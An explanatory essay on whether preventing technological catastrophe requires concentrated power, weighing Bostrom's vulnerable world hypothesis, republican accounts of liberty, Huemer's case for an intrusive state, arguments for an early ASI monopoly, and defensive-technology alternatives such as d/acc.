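# Power concentration, individual liberty and the prevention of technological catastrophe

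## What is being traded: safety, liberty and the distribution of power

Political philosophers have long asked how much power a state needs to protect people from one another, and how people can then protect themselves from the state. Technology changes both questions. For most of history, only an army could destroy a city. Nuclear weapons gave that ability to a handful of governments, and future advances, especially in biology, could give small groups or even one person a comparable ability. To prevent a single such act, a government, or several acting together, might have to watch a great many people closely and stop some of them before they had done anything. The same advances may also make governments and some companies much harder to restrain.

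The two questions here are whether concentrated power and individual liberty can coexist when technology is very powerful, and how much concentration it would take to remove catastrophic risks rather than reduce them. Power is concentrated when a few people or bodies can decide important matters for many, with little chance that anyone will check or remove them. Concentration comes in degrees and has several dimensions, such as how many people decide, over what, and for how long, so the second question is unlikely to have a single number as its answer.

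### Catastrophic and existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, counts an event as the devastation of civilization if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or as a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. With about eight billion people alive, that is 1.2 billion deaths. According to Bostrom, 15 per cent is more than double the share of humanity that the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War killed together. Catastrophic risk is the risk of an event on this scale.

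Existential risk is a narrower category, covering only human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential. An engineered pandemic that killed 1.5 billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be catastrophic but not existential. A regime that nobody could ever remove might be an existential catastrophe even without mass killing, if it permanently closed off most of humanity's potential. A measure against catastrophic risk could therefore carry an existential risk if it made such a regime more likely.

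Bostrom picks the lower threshold because he is asking which outcomes are bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures. He suggests that even people who are deeply suspicious of surveillance would presumably accept a lot more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region. That seems right, but it depends mostly on the surveillance being truly necessary.

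Even a greatly reduced risk can remain high over a long period. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 in 100 each year. Over a century, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. If a government cuts the yearly chance tenfold, the figure for the century falls to about 10 per cent (1 − 0.999^100). That is a large improvement, but few people would knowingly accept a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. To remove the risk, the government would have to keep the yearly chance so close to zero that the total risk stays negligible for as long as the dangerous technology exists.

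Targeted measures, such as background checks in some laboratories or routing DNA synthesis through a few closely monitored providers, can reduce some of the risk. Bostrom warns that such protection covers only some of the possible hazards and may be temporary, and thinks that a general ability to withstand them would take far more. The argument for concentrated power may therefore be strong if the aim is to eliminate the risk, but weak if the aim is to cut it tenfold. Concentrated power also carries risks of its own. A monitoring system that ended all attacks but had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny would again leave about a 10 per cent chance of disaster over the century.

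### Three senses of liberty

Liberty in its most familiar sense, which Berlin (1969) called "negative" liberty in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, is the area within which a person can act without obstruction by others. It depends on how far control reaches, not on who exercises it. Berlin pointed out that a "liberal-minded despot" could leave his subjects a wide area of personal freedom, possibly wider than some democracies do.

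Philip Pettit, the leading contemporary theorist of republicanism, a political tradition that goes back to the Roman republic, thinks that liberty requires more than non-interference. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) defines interfering with a choice as removing an option, replacing it (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these. A person is dominated when another agent has the power to interfere with their choices more or less at will, even if the agent never uses it. Pettit's example is an employee whose employer could fire them for speaking out about the government. If the employer lets them speak at election time, they still speak only by permission, which Pettit calls latitude rather than liberty.

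People can be dominated without feeling it, since they may learn only years later that someone had such power. Pettit's standard for non-domination is the "eyeball test": people should have enough security in their basic liberties, such as communicating, associating and changing where they live, to look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. This does not require perfect insulation from everyone else.

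Some critics reply that non-domination is only an obscure name for being reliably safe from interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives Pettit's answer: a slave with an exceptionally kind master may be quite safe from interference, but he still has a master. Republicans hold that the slave becomes freer only if the master's power over him is reduced, however kind the master is. The encyclopedia also gives a good reason to keep non-interference on the list. A community that regulated life down to the smallest detail, always under known and non-arbitrary rules, would have little domination but hardly any individual choice, and most people would not want to live there.

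Political liberty, the third sense, is having a share in deciding who governs and how. It overlaps with what Berlin called "positive" liberty, which begins with the wish to be one's own master, but it need not involve his wider concept or the dangers he saw in it (chiefly that rulers coerce people in the name of what they "really" want). Its loss is central to the worry about concentrated power at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on pressing global problems. *Extreme power concentration*, its article on the subject, describes a future in which the vast majority of people would have no meaningful say in the decisions that shape their lives.

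These senses can come apart, and monitoring is the case where they do so most clearly. Imagine a government that fears home-made plagues and records every message, purchase and journey in the country. A small staff searches the records only for signs of weapon-making. They never leak a file or pursue a critic, and they arrest one or two people a decade, all of them guilty. Almost everyone reads, travels, worships and protests as before, so liberty as non-interference is largely intact. (Largely, because people who believe that everything is on the record may grow guarded and conventional, as Bostrom notes, even if nobody punishes them.)

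If no court, rule or election restrained the staff, they could open anyone's file and use it as they liked. Every resident would then speak and associate only by the staff's good will, like Pettit's employee, and would have lost liberty as non-domination. Sharp (2014), in *nothing to hide nothing to fear retorts*, quotes the historian Quentin Skinner's argument that someone's mere power to read our email "leaves us at the mercy of arbitrary power", even if they promise not to use it. Political liberty would also be in danger, since whoever holds the archive would know an opposition's plans as soon as its members discussed them.

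A monitoring system on standby raises the same problem. Bostrom considers building an intrusive surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused, and concedes that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism". For someone who cares only about interference, such a system does little harm until someone activates it. On Pettit's view, the harm begins as soon as the system works, unless something reliably controls the people who can activate it.

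According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, republicans disagree about what sort of control is enough to prevent domination. Some require effective rules that everyone concerned knows, while others require control by the affected people themselves. Pettit's older entry, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), lists the traditional devices, among them a constitution, regular elections, general laws, separate courts and citizens who keep watch on the government. With enough of these in place, monitoring need not dominate anyone. *A Neo-Republican Theory of Just State Surveillance* (2020) defends roughly this position, arguing that state surveillance is a serious potential source of domination but can still serve legitimate republican ends. But the archive also contains records on judges, legislators and journalists, so the system may weaken the checks that are supposed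 to restrain it.

Niko Kolodny, to whom Pettit is replying, puts more weight on subordination, or being set beneath another person in a hierarchy, than on domination. As Pettit describes Kolodny's account, only individual people can stand in that relation, and the stronger party may be able to undo it by declining to use or endorse their power. A restrained, impersonal monitoring state would be hard to fault for subordination, so it looks less bad on Kolodny's theory than on Pettit's, although Kolodny grants that subjection to an alien power may also be objectionable.

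Non-domination does not always favour less monitoring, either. Someone who knows how to make a plague at home, and that nobody could stop them, has the power to interfere at will with everyone in reach. Republicans have always wanted a state strong enough to protect people from such private power, which is why Pettit's entry calls the state a two-edged sword.

### Whose liberty is at stake

John Stuart Mill's harm principle, in its familiar form, allows society to coerce people against their will only to prevent harm to others. He also defines freedom as seeking what we think good for ourselves however we choose, provided we do not try to deprive anyone else of the same freedom. Isaiah Berlin makes a similar point with the old saying that freedom for the pike is death for the minnows. Nobody has a right to commit mass murder, so a would-be mass murderer loses nothing of value when the police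 stop him. The liberty at stake belongs to innocent people who are put under surveillance, must apply for a licence, or may no longer do certain research.

Screening for rare attackers would flag a great many innocent people. In a country of 100 million people, ten of whom are planning a catastrophic attack, a method that caught all ten and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in a thousand would flag about 100,000 innocent people, or 10,000 for each plotter. This may be tolerable if flagging leads to a discreet second check, but it is monstrous if it leads to prison. Bostrom mentions a policy of locking people up whenever unreliable indicators suggest a greater than 1 per cent probability that they will attempt to destroy a city. Among prisoners just above that threshold, about 99 in every 100 would be innocent. He does not endorse the policy, but he predicts that the public would probably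 support something close to it after a few great cities had been ruined.

Research is a harder case for Mill's principle. A biologist who studies how a virus spreads is not trying to deprive anyone of anything, and the reason to forbid the work is that a stranger might misuse the results. The principle can be extended to cover imposing risk on others, and laws on explosives already apply it this way. But much useful knowledge slightly raises the chance that someone will do harm, so the extended principle needs a rule for how much risk is too much, and Mill's principle does not include one.

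Berlin himself accepted that liberty can be traded for other goods. In a 1962 television interview, reprinted in the online edition of *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he gave two adequate reasons for controlling people: to stop them from taking away the freedom of others, and to secure other goods, such as security or peace. But he added that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom", so the biologist who loses a line of work to a ban has lost some freedom even if the ban is justified.

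### The option frontier

The option frontier is the set of best combinations of safety and liberty that a society can attain with the technology and institutions of its time. The idea comes from a debate about counter-terrorism after 2001. *Security and Liberty* (Vermeule 2014) restates the thesis that Vermeule and Eric Posner, a fellow legal scholar, advanced in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). A society below the frontier can improve both security and liberty by changing its policy, but a society on the frontier can increase one only by reducing the other.

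An example with invented numbers illustrates this. A society chooses between two levels of safety, a yearly chance of catastrophic attack of either 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, and between two monitoring designs. In the first design, one agency keeps all the records and can search them at will. The second uses structured transparency, so a search reveals only the facts an inspector needs, and several independent bodies must consent before anyone sees more. A single score from 0 to 100 combines all three senses of liberty.

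| Monitoring design | Yearly risk | Liberty today | Liberty after cheap protection | Liberty after cheap destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | 1 in 100 | 50 | 70 | 25 |
| One agency | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| Structured transparency | 1 in 100 | 80 | 95 | 40 |
| Structured transparency | 1 in 1,000 | 55 | 85 | not attainable |

Today's frontier consists of the two structured-transparency options. Moving from the lower level of safety to the higher reduces the liberty score by 25 points, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is worth it. Suppose, though, that the society currently has the single agency and a risk of 1 in 100, perhaps because the agency has successfully resisted outside control. This society is inside the frontier, because switching to structured transparency could cut its risk tenfold and also raise its liberty score from 50 to 55. A politician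 who says that more safety must lower the score by 30 points, from 50 to 20, is wrongly assuming that the society has to keep the single agency.

Inventions move the frontier. Suppose engineers develop cheap air filters that stop most airborne infections indoors. The frontier moves outward because less monitoring now achieves the same safety, and a tenfold cut in risk takes away 10 points of liberty instead of 25. Now suppose instead that someone publishes an easy recipe for a deadly virus. The frontier moves inward, and even the old risk of 1 in 100 leaves only 40 points of liberty. An attack takes hours to prepare, which is too little time for several bodies to give their consent. Concentrating power in the single agency was simply a worse option before the recipe, but it is now the only way to reach a risk of 1 in 1,000, and it leaves 10 points of liberty.

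*Security vs. Liberty: On Emotions and Cognition*, whose abstract Blackman (2011) reproduces, uses cognitive theory about how people make decisions to challenge the basic assumptions of the trade-off, including one about comparability between persons. Comparing people is a problem for the example above, because a single score for a whole society doesn't show who is harmed. A policy that leaves most people unaffected may end a virologist's career or expose a dissident. The score also doesn't show which sense of liberty has suffered. Someone who gives little weight to domination would score the well-behaved single agency far higher than 50, and the two designs might hardly differ for that person.

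Vermeule replies to other critics that their points are consistent with the thesis, because a society may well be below the frontier, and liberty may be part of what security means, but the frontier would still exist. A contributor to Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007) on the book similarly found the frontier's existence "unassailable". This seems correct but modest, since there will be some frontier whenever both goods matter and options are limited. Its existence implies nothing about how steep it is, how far inside it a society is, or which way the next invention will move it.

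Bostrom argues that if the world is vulnerable, in the sense that some future technology would make devastation extremely likely by default, then general protection requires far stronger policing and global governance. He leaves open whether these would be desirable overall. Advocates of defensive technology reply that protective inventions and better-designed institutions can improve the trade-off, so that much of the safety can be had while giving up little liberty. 80,000 Hours, writing about advanced AI, considers extreme concentration of power one of the most pressing dangers in its own right, because the few people in control could do enormous harm and then make their position permanent.

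## The case that some hazards can be removed only by concentrated power

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do moderate harm or have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. (European seafaring and weapons ruined many indigenous societies, but those societies had not invented them.) He thinks nobody has drawn a black ball yet, and he credits luck rather than wise policy. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. If the urn holds a black ball and research continues, somebody will eventually draw it.

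Bostrom's main illustration, "easy nukes", changes one fact in the history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb later turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough.

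In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret. But if he told other physicists why they should stop publishing, he would spread the secret, and if he gave no reason, most of them would ignore him. The government could ban nuclear physics, but some of the banned physicists would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. The government could also try to confiscate the ingredients. Civilization needs metal, so the police would go after glass and batteries, but pieces of glass would remain in the landscape for years. In the scenario that Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are destroyed, people live without glass or electricity, and the authorities rely on informants, house raids and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

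Nuclear weapons are hard to make because of a fact of physics that Szilard could not have known when he first thought of a chain reaction. The thought experiment makes a convincing case that the institutions of the time would probably have failed if the physics had been different. It does not establish whether any real technology resembles the imagined weapon made with a battery and glass.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

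The hypothesis, put simply, is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's more exact version is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point have capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". A world in that condition has three features:

1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people and intervene reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
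2. The capacity for global governance is limited too. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when states think their vital security is at stake.
3. People and states have diverse motives. Many of them act largely out of self-interest, and a few people are undeterrable attackers (the "apocalyptic residual"), who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

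The condition is only "semi" anarchic because most states control most of what happens on their territory. But murders still happen even though every state forbids them. Bostrom worries that this small failure rate, which societies can withstand today, would be fatal if each murderer could kill a million people.

The hypothesis is conditional, so a vulnerable world can still survive if it changes these features enough and in time. A vulnerability can also close by itself if somebody invents affordable protection against the weapon, or if society regresses so far that nobody can build the weapon.

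### Four kinds of vulnerability

"Easy nukes" is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that undeterrable attackers will devastate civilization by default. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable, which would mean more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. If each of 8,000 attackers could kill a million people, 1,200 successful attacks would kill 15 per cent of humanity, Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization. If the police stopped 80 per cent of the attackers, the remaining 1,600 would still kill 1.6 billion people. The attackers would not have to cooperate or even know of one another.

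The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably escape destruction. If they could instead spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, one success would be enough, and Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. He notes that Aum Shinrikyo (the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995) and Al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

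Type-2a vulnerabilities come from powerful actors, usually states, that have an incentive to cause mass destruction. By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had nuclear forces that could survive a surprise attack and strike back, which gave both a good reason not to attack. Bostrom imagines a world in which missile submarines are easy to track, warheads are more fragile, and missile launches are very hard to detect. The side that struck first would annihilate the other and be nearly unscathed. Each government might then attack merely because it feared that the other was about to, even if no one had unusual motives.

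In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do a little damage for ordinary reasons such as money or convenience. The example is a worse version of global warming, in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, and emissions that in reality lead to about 3 degrees of warming might lead to 15 or 20. No single person could cause this warming or prevent it by driving less.

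Bostrom reserves Type-0 for accidental devastation, where people would go ahead even if they were well coordinated, because they had underestimated the danger. In 1954 American scientists underestimated the yield of a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo. They expected 6 megatons, or 8 at most, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. A decade earlier, other scientists had correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Had they been wrong, Bostrom would hesitate to call the result a pure accident. The Manhattan Project's leaders might have knowingly accepted a 1 per cent risk for fear that Germany would get the bomb first, which would make it a problem of incentives. His clearer example is a particle physics experiment that turns the planet into "strange matter". Physicists have concluded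 that the chance of this is negligible, but their analysis could contain a mistake.

Lone attackers are central to only one of these four types. Watching citizens would do little about a nuclear standoff between governments, for example. Rulers can also be a more direct danger. Bostrom describes a special case of Type-2a in which AI-run police can suppress any revolt and robots can replace workers, so a regime could kill much of its own population without losing power or wrecking its economy. He adds that in many such scenarios the rulers would also have less to gain from killing people. Still, the policing power that might protect against lone attackers makes this other vulnerability worse.

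### Why halting technology or changing motives achieves little

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. He thinks the first two have limited promise.

He uses "technology" very broadly to include scientific ideas and ways of organizing institutions. Stopping it altogether would require people everywhere to more or less stop inventing things. That is unrealistic, and the resulting permanent stagnation might itself be an existential catastrophe. Giving up particular lines of research is more sensible. His example is the use of lasers to enrich uranium, which could make it easier to produce bomb material in a small, inconspicuous plant. Slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly make up for that. He also supports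 slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, so that the protection arrives first or at least soon after. But if the attacker still has the advantage once both technologies are mature, this only delays the danger.

Changing motives would do little to reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of undeterrable attackers might cut this risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive the technology would be, so devastating civilization might take one attacker or thousands, and he suggests treating each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely.

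In the earlier example of 8,000 attackers, if a Type-1 vulnerability exists, the number of attackers needed to cause disaster is between 1 and 8,000. Cutting the total to 4,000 averts disaster only if more than 4,000 are needed. On a logarithmic scale, the interval from 4,000 to 8,000 is ln 2 / ln 8,000 of the whole range, or about 8 per cent. Even if 99 per cent of the attackers changed their minds, leaving 80, the risk would fall by only about half (ln 100 / ln 8,000, or about 51 per cent).

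These results depend heavily on the assumption about orders of magnitude. If the number of attackers needed were equally likely to be any number from 1 to 8,000, halving the attackers would halve the risk. The logarithmic assumption seems more reasonable when people don't know even the rough scale of the weapon, but better knowledge about a specific technology could easily overturn it.

Changing motives looks more promising where only a few actors matter. A nuclear first strike would be much less of a worry if the superpowers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. To show why changing motives would help less with mass behaviour, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of their annual income, but devastates civilization if half of humanity takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would be enough to tempt half the world. Doubling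 people's altruism, so that they held out until the saving reached 2 per cent, would prevent disaster only if the actual saving fell between 1 and 2 per cent.

More specific countermeasures also have gaps. Controlling access to materials works well for plutonium but not for something as common as glass. Punishment doesn't deter someone who is willing to die. If one laboratory becomes more cautious, a less cautious one may do the experiment instead. Bostrom therefore considers none of these measures a general solution.

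### Policing, global governance and the High-tech Panopticon

This leaves policing and governance. If a weapon is easy to make and some attackers cannot be deterred, a state would need to watch its citizens closely enough to intercept anybody who starts preparing an attack. Bostrom calls his illustration of this the "High-tech Panopticon".

Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. It continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, and software classifies the wearer's activity, hand movements and nearby objects in real time. If something seems suspicious, the software sends the feed to a monitoring station, where an officer watches and listens. The officer can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places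 with adequate sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation. Software and human overseers monitor the officers.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if it cost about US$140 per person a year. For eight billion people, that is US$1.12 trillion a year. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world output of US$126.3 trillion for 2026 at market exchange rates, so the share would be about 0.9 per cent. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, projected output is US$222.8 trillion and the share 0.5 per cent.

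| Year | People (rounded) | Total cost at US$140 each | Share at market rates | Share at purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7.7 billion | US$1.08 trillion | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 2026 | 8 billion | US$1.12 trillion | 0.9% | 0.5% |

When Bostrom published the figure, it was correct only at purchasing power parity, but it is now correct on both measures. Part of the change is just inflation, which raises world output in dollars while the US$140 stays fixed.

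The more serious problem is that US$140 is a supposition about how far the price might fall, not an estimate of what the system would cost. Paying people to review alarms could be very expensive. Suppose each false alarm takes an officer five minutes and an officer works 1,800 hours a year. One false alarm per wearer per year would require about 370,000 officers worldwide. One per wearer per *day* would require about 135 million, whose pay, at US$10,000 a year each, would come to US$1.35 trillion, more than the whole budget. The software would therefore have to be very good at ignoring harmless activities such as chopping vegetables or mixing cement.

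The system would also take a much larger share of the economy in poor countries than it would on average worldwide. In a country with an annual output of US$1,000 per person, it would take 14 per cent, so richer states would probably have to pay for it. Bostrom thinks that at US$140 per person the system might save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many forms of ordinary crime. He may be right about the money, but the calculation doesn't include the loss of liberty.

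Policing within states may not be enough either. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one state that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone. Bostrom compares such a state, even one that is otherwise well governed and declines because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. He thinks other states would have grounds for complaint, and that an effective global institution could compel the state to comply. To prevent a nuclear first strike, a global institution could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and carry out inspections as intrusive as necessary. It might also keep a nuclear arsenal of its own in case anyone tried to rearm.

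Bostrom gives no overall verdict on whether anyone should create these powers. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The chance that it is true is a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the chance. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages of these powers, partly because they are already well known, but he accepts that a world government captured by a pernicious ideology could permanently end political progress. He limits his argument to the powers needed against the very worst outcomes. He also worries that a monitoring system would take too long to build after a danger became obvious.

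The argument rules out other general solutions, but a particular hazard may still have its own remedy. Widespread monitoring is the only remaining option for a hazard if its ingredients are everywhere, some attackers cannot be deterred, and nobody can develop affordable protection in time. The "easy nukes" scenario meets all three conditions by definition, but anyone applying the argument to a real technology would have to establish each one separately.

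### A libertarian's argument against liberty

In *The Case for Tyranny*, Michael Huemer (2020) is less tentative about whether such a technology will appear. Huemer, a libertarian philosopher at the University of Colorado, presents the argument as an important objection to his own view, and one he finds hard to answer. He admits that he picked the title to attract clicks, and the argument supports what he calls "a pretty intrusive state", not concentration camps or bans on criticizing the government.

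He begins by calculating that if humanity lasts another million years, with an average population of eight billion and an average lifespan of 80 years, there will be 100 trillion future lives. A decision that adds a one in a million chance of extinction this century would then mean an expected loss of 100 million lives, though most people would laugh at anyone who worried about it.

Huemer then claims that advances in technology nearly always have three features. They are more potent, so people can produce larger effects. They are more efficient, so the effects take less money, time and expertise. And they remain "pervertable", his word for open to misuse. Jet aircraft need a great deal of energy to carry hundreds of people across oceans, and on 11 September 2001 terrorists used that energy against buildings. A cheap device that lets an amateur design a cuter kitten might also let an amateur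 design a virus that spreads like Covid-19 and kills like AIDS. If the three features persist, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything, cheaply and easily.

Somebody will then do it, because people are diverse and there are eight billion of them. Even if each person had only a one in a billion chance of wanting to destroy the world, the chance that at least one would want to is 1 − (1 − 10^−9)^(8 × 10^9), or about 99.97 per cent.

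The extrapolation is the weakest step. By Huemer's account, the deadliest attack by private individuals so far killed thousands of people. An attack that killed everyone would have to kill about a million times as many, and it isn't obvious that the trend continues that far. More potent and efficient tools also help defenders. When a reader asked why technology should grow more powerful only for destruction, Huemer answered that he doesn't assume this. But he does assume that destroying things is generally easier than protecting them, and his conclusion doesn't follow without that assumption.

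Huemer considers three solutions. The first is for governments to tightly control the most dangerous technologies, which has worked for nuclear weapons because there are few technologies like them. This may stop working when there are many such technologies, since nobody can anticipate every way of ending the world. The second, defensive technology, has the same problem, and defence costs more than attack. The third is to monitor everyone at all times, which he says should apply especially to government officials. He left a fourth entry blank and asked readers to fill it in.

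One reader objected that the state has historically been the best tool for destroying entire peoples. Huemer agreed, but replied that this doesn't tell us what to do about crazy individuals, and that we need a solution to all the existential risks. That is a fair reply to someone who wants no state at all. It is also an argument against total monitoring, which would have to stop dangerous individuals without making states much more dangerous.

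Another suggestion was to make manufacturers and sellers liable for what their customers do, so that they would vet buyers carefully. This would spread policing among many firms, and it could work well for moderately dangerous products. But liability is a weak incentive for the most dangerous ones, because no company could pay damages for a billion deaths and few of those harmed would survive to sue.

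A third reader argued that the end of privacy would not be tyranny, because hunter-gatherers had no privacy and no tyrants. But in a small band everyone can watch everyone else, including the leader. In a country of 100 million people, only an organization can watch everyone, and ordinary people cannot watch the organization in the same way. Huemer's condition about officials is therefore crucial, but he doesn't explain who would enforce it.

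In a comment, one reader also cited an earlier argument of the same kind. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu advocate massive surveillance together with moral enhancement, which means altering people, perhaps genetically, to make them less likely to do evil. The reader thought successful enhancement might make a surveillance state unnecessary, but found the idea very speculative.

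Huemer's answer to a similar proposal about upbringing also applies here. Evolution programmed people to survive and reproduce, and culture trains them not to murder, yet some people kill themselves, choose celibacy or commit murder. These influences make such behaviour rare, but not rare enough if every one of eight billion people could destroy the world. Bostrom's published analysis leads to much the same objection, since removing 99 per cent of the attackers may leave half of the risk. He cites Persson and Savulescu for the more modest claim that a slightly kinder population might cooperate better and so build stronger institutions. Enhancement would also raise its own problem of power, because the people who most need altering are presumably among the least likely to volunteer, so somebody would have to force them.

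### A monopoly before the weapons spread

The Panopticon and Huemer's monitoring would both apply to everyone, more or less indefinitely. Felix (2025) proposes concentrating power much earlier, at the level of governments. Felix's post on the forum LessWrong, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human.

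The argument starts from the claims that ASI could make it possible to build cheap, extremely destructive weapons and that the cost of training an advanced AI system falls quickly as algorithms improve. It concludes that if governments let the technology spread at first, they will have to police more and more people by ever more invasive means, until policing fails. Early control is therefore supposed to be more effective and less intrusive than late control. This is the most interesting part of the argument for anyone who cares about liberty, because it presents concentrated power as a way to avoid mass surveillance.

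Felix assumes that at least some of these weapons will be offence-dominant, meaning that attacking takes far fewer resources than defending. Mutual deterrence might restrain two or three holders but fails as the number grows. On this view, the only realistic option is a central authority with enough strategic advantage over everyone else to check whether they are building the weapons and stop them. Felix predicts that the American and Chinese governments will nationalize the first laboratories to build ASI, and hopes that they will then agree to keep others out, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. The two governments might take over the entire AI supply chain. Other people could still use AI after the authority had restricted its dangerous abilities, such as a system that could invent medicines but not help with bioweapons.

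Felix accepts that this would leave the rest of humanity subject to the whims of two governments, but suggests that most people "might end up ok". ASI could produce so much that a good life for everyone would cost a tiny fraction of total output. Most people are at least slightly altruistic, and even if only a few of the rulers wanted to pay for everybody's welfare, they could easily afford it.

Felix uses an analogy to North Korea to answer the worry that ruthless rulers would eventually push the altruists aside. The United States is far stronger militarily but does not overthrow North Korea because it has nuclear weapons. An altruistic ruler with comparable weapons could threaten to retaliate against anyone who tried to disempower them or harm the civilians they protect. Material inequality would be enormous, but Felix considers this unimportant as long as those at the bottom live comfortably.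 He prefers other outcomes, such as permanently guaranteeing everyone's welfare and political rights when ASI first appears.

A reader's reply disputes nearly all of this. The reader argues that many people have an urge to power and "an urge to lord it over others" that is much stronger than their altruism, so a world at the mercy of a few powerful people would contain a lot of abuse and a little altruism. According to the reader, ordinary people gained political influence because they became dangerous. Once a peasant with a gun could kill a knight, rulers had to take the masses into account. Economic usefulness had never protected them, since a slave can mine diamonds and remain a slave. The reader also draws the opposite lesson from the North Korean example. Nuclear weapons protect the regime from foreigners, but its citizens have nothing to threaten it with, and they live under horrifying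 oppression.

The reader seems right that altruism is a weak safeguard. Even if the rulers were generous, people would live comfortably only by the rulers' permission, much like Pettit's slave with an exceptionally kind master. The post therefore shows at best that a monopoly is compatible with welfare. Its protection against ruthless rulers also requires at least two independent armed groups, one of which cares about civilians, because nobody could retaliate against a single group with complete control.

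But the reader's solution is to spread the power to threaten, and the reply calls cheap offence-dominant weapons "a good thing" for this reason. That is much harder to accept for a pathogen than for a gun. A peasant could aim a gun at a knight, but nobody can aim a contagious virus at the government, and its victims would mostly be the people the weapon was supposed to protect. The reader argues that a handful of people will never be able to *defeat* the strongest powers, because bioweapons are slow and drones can stop other drones. Even if that is true, an attacker who wants to kill a billion people and can't be deterred doesn't need to defeat an army.

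## The case that technology can reduce the trade-off

Bostrom, Huemer and Felix each conclude that protective technology won't be enough. Other writers think they give up on it too soon. The best known is probably Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum. He proposes "d/acc", short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants people to keep advancing technology, but to favour inventions that help defenders more than attackers and don't give more power to a central authority.

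In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin defends the idea by considering what happens without each part of it. Decentralization without defence may avoid a dictatorship, but where attackers have the advantage, it leaves people at constant risk of catastrophe, or of someone taking permanent control by offering protection. Slowing technology down gives up large benefits and lets cheaters get ahead. Buterin counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far, but doubts that such restraint can work forever. He argues that people who favour centrally controlled defence, with Bostrom's freedom tag as the extreme case, overlook how often the central authority is itself the source of the risk. As examples, he writes that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

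The claim about research remains unproven. The other example is better, because a central authority that is wrong about how a disease spreads can lead many countries to take the wrong precautions at once.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine add a political argument in *The Intelligence Curse*. The title refers to the danger that states and companies will lose a reason to care about people once advanced AI means they no longer need people's work. Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely to prevent this, but they accept that wide access could help someone cause a catastrophe. They also expect that even a limited disaster would bring demands to lock the technology down, and that governments would respond by taking powers they never give back. They cite the "dictatorship of the proletariat", which Marxist-Leninist theory called temporary but which gave Stalin a stronger state with no reason to fade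 away. They conclude that people who care about liberty should be the strongest advocates of technology that prevents catastrophes, because it removes the reason to centralize.

This argument doesn't require perfect protection, because every disaster that filters or vaccines prevent is one fewer occasion for emergency powers. Drago and Laine's recommendations would still reduce liberty, though much less than the Panopticon would. They include identity checks and purchase tracking for dangerous biological materials, and a ban on research that creates pathogens capable of causing pandemics.

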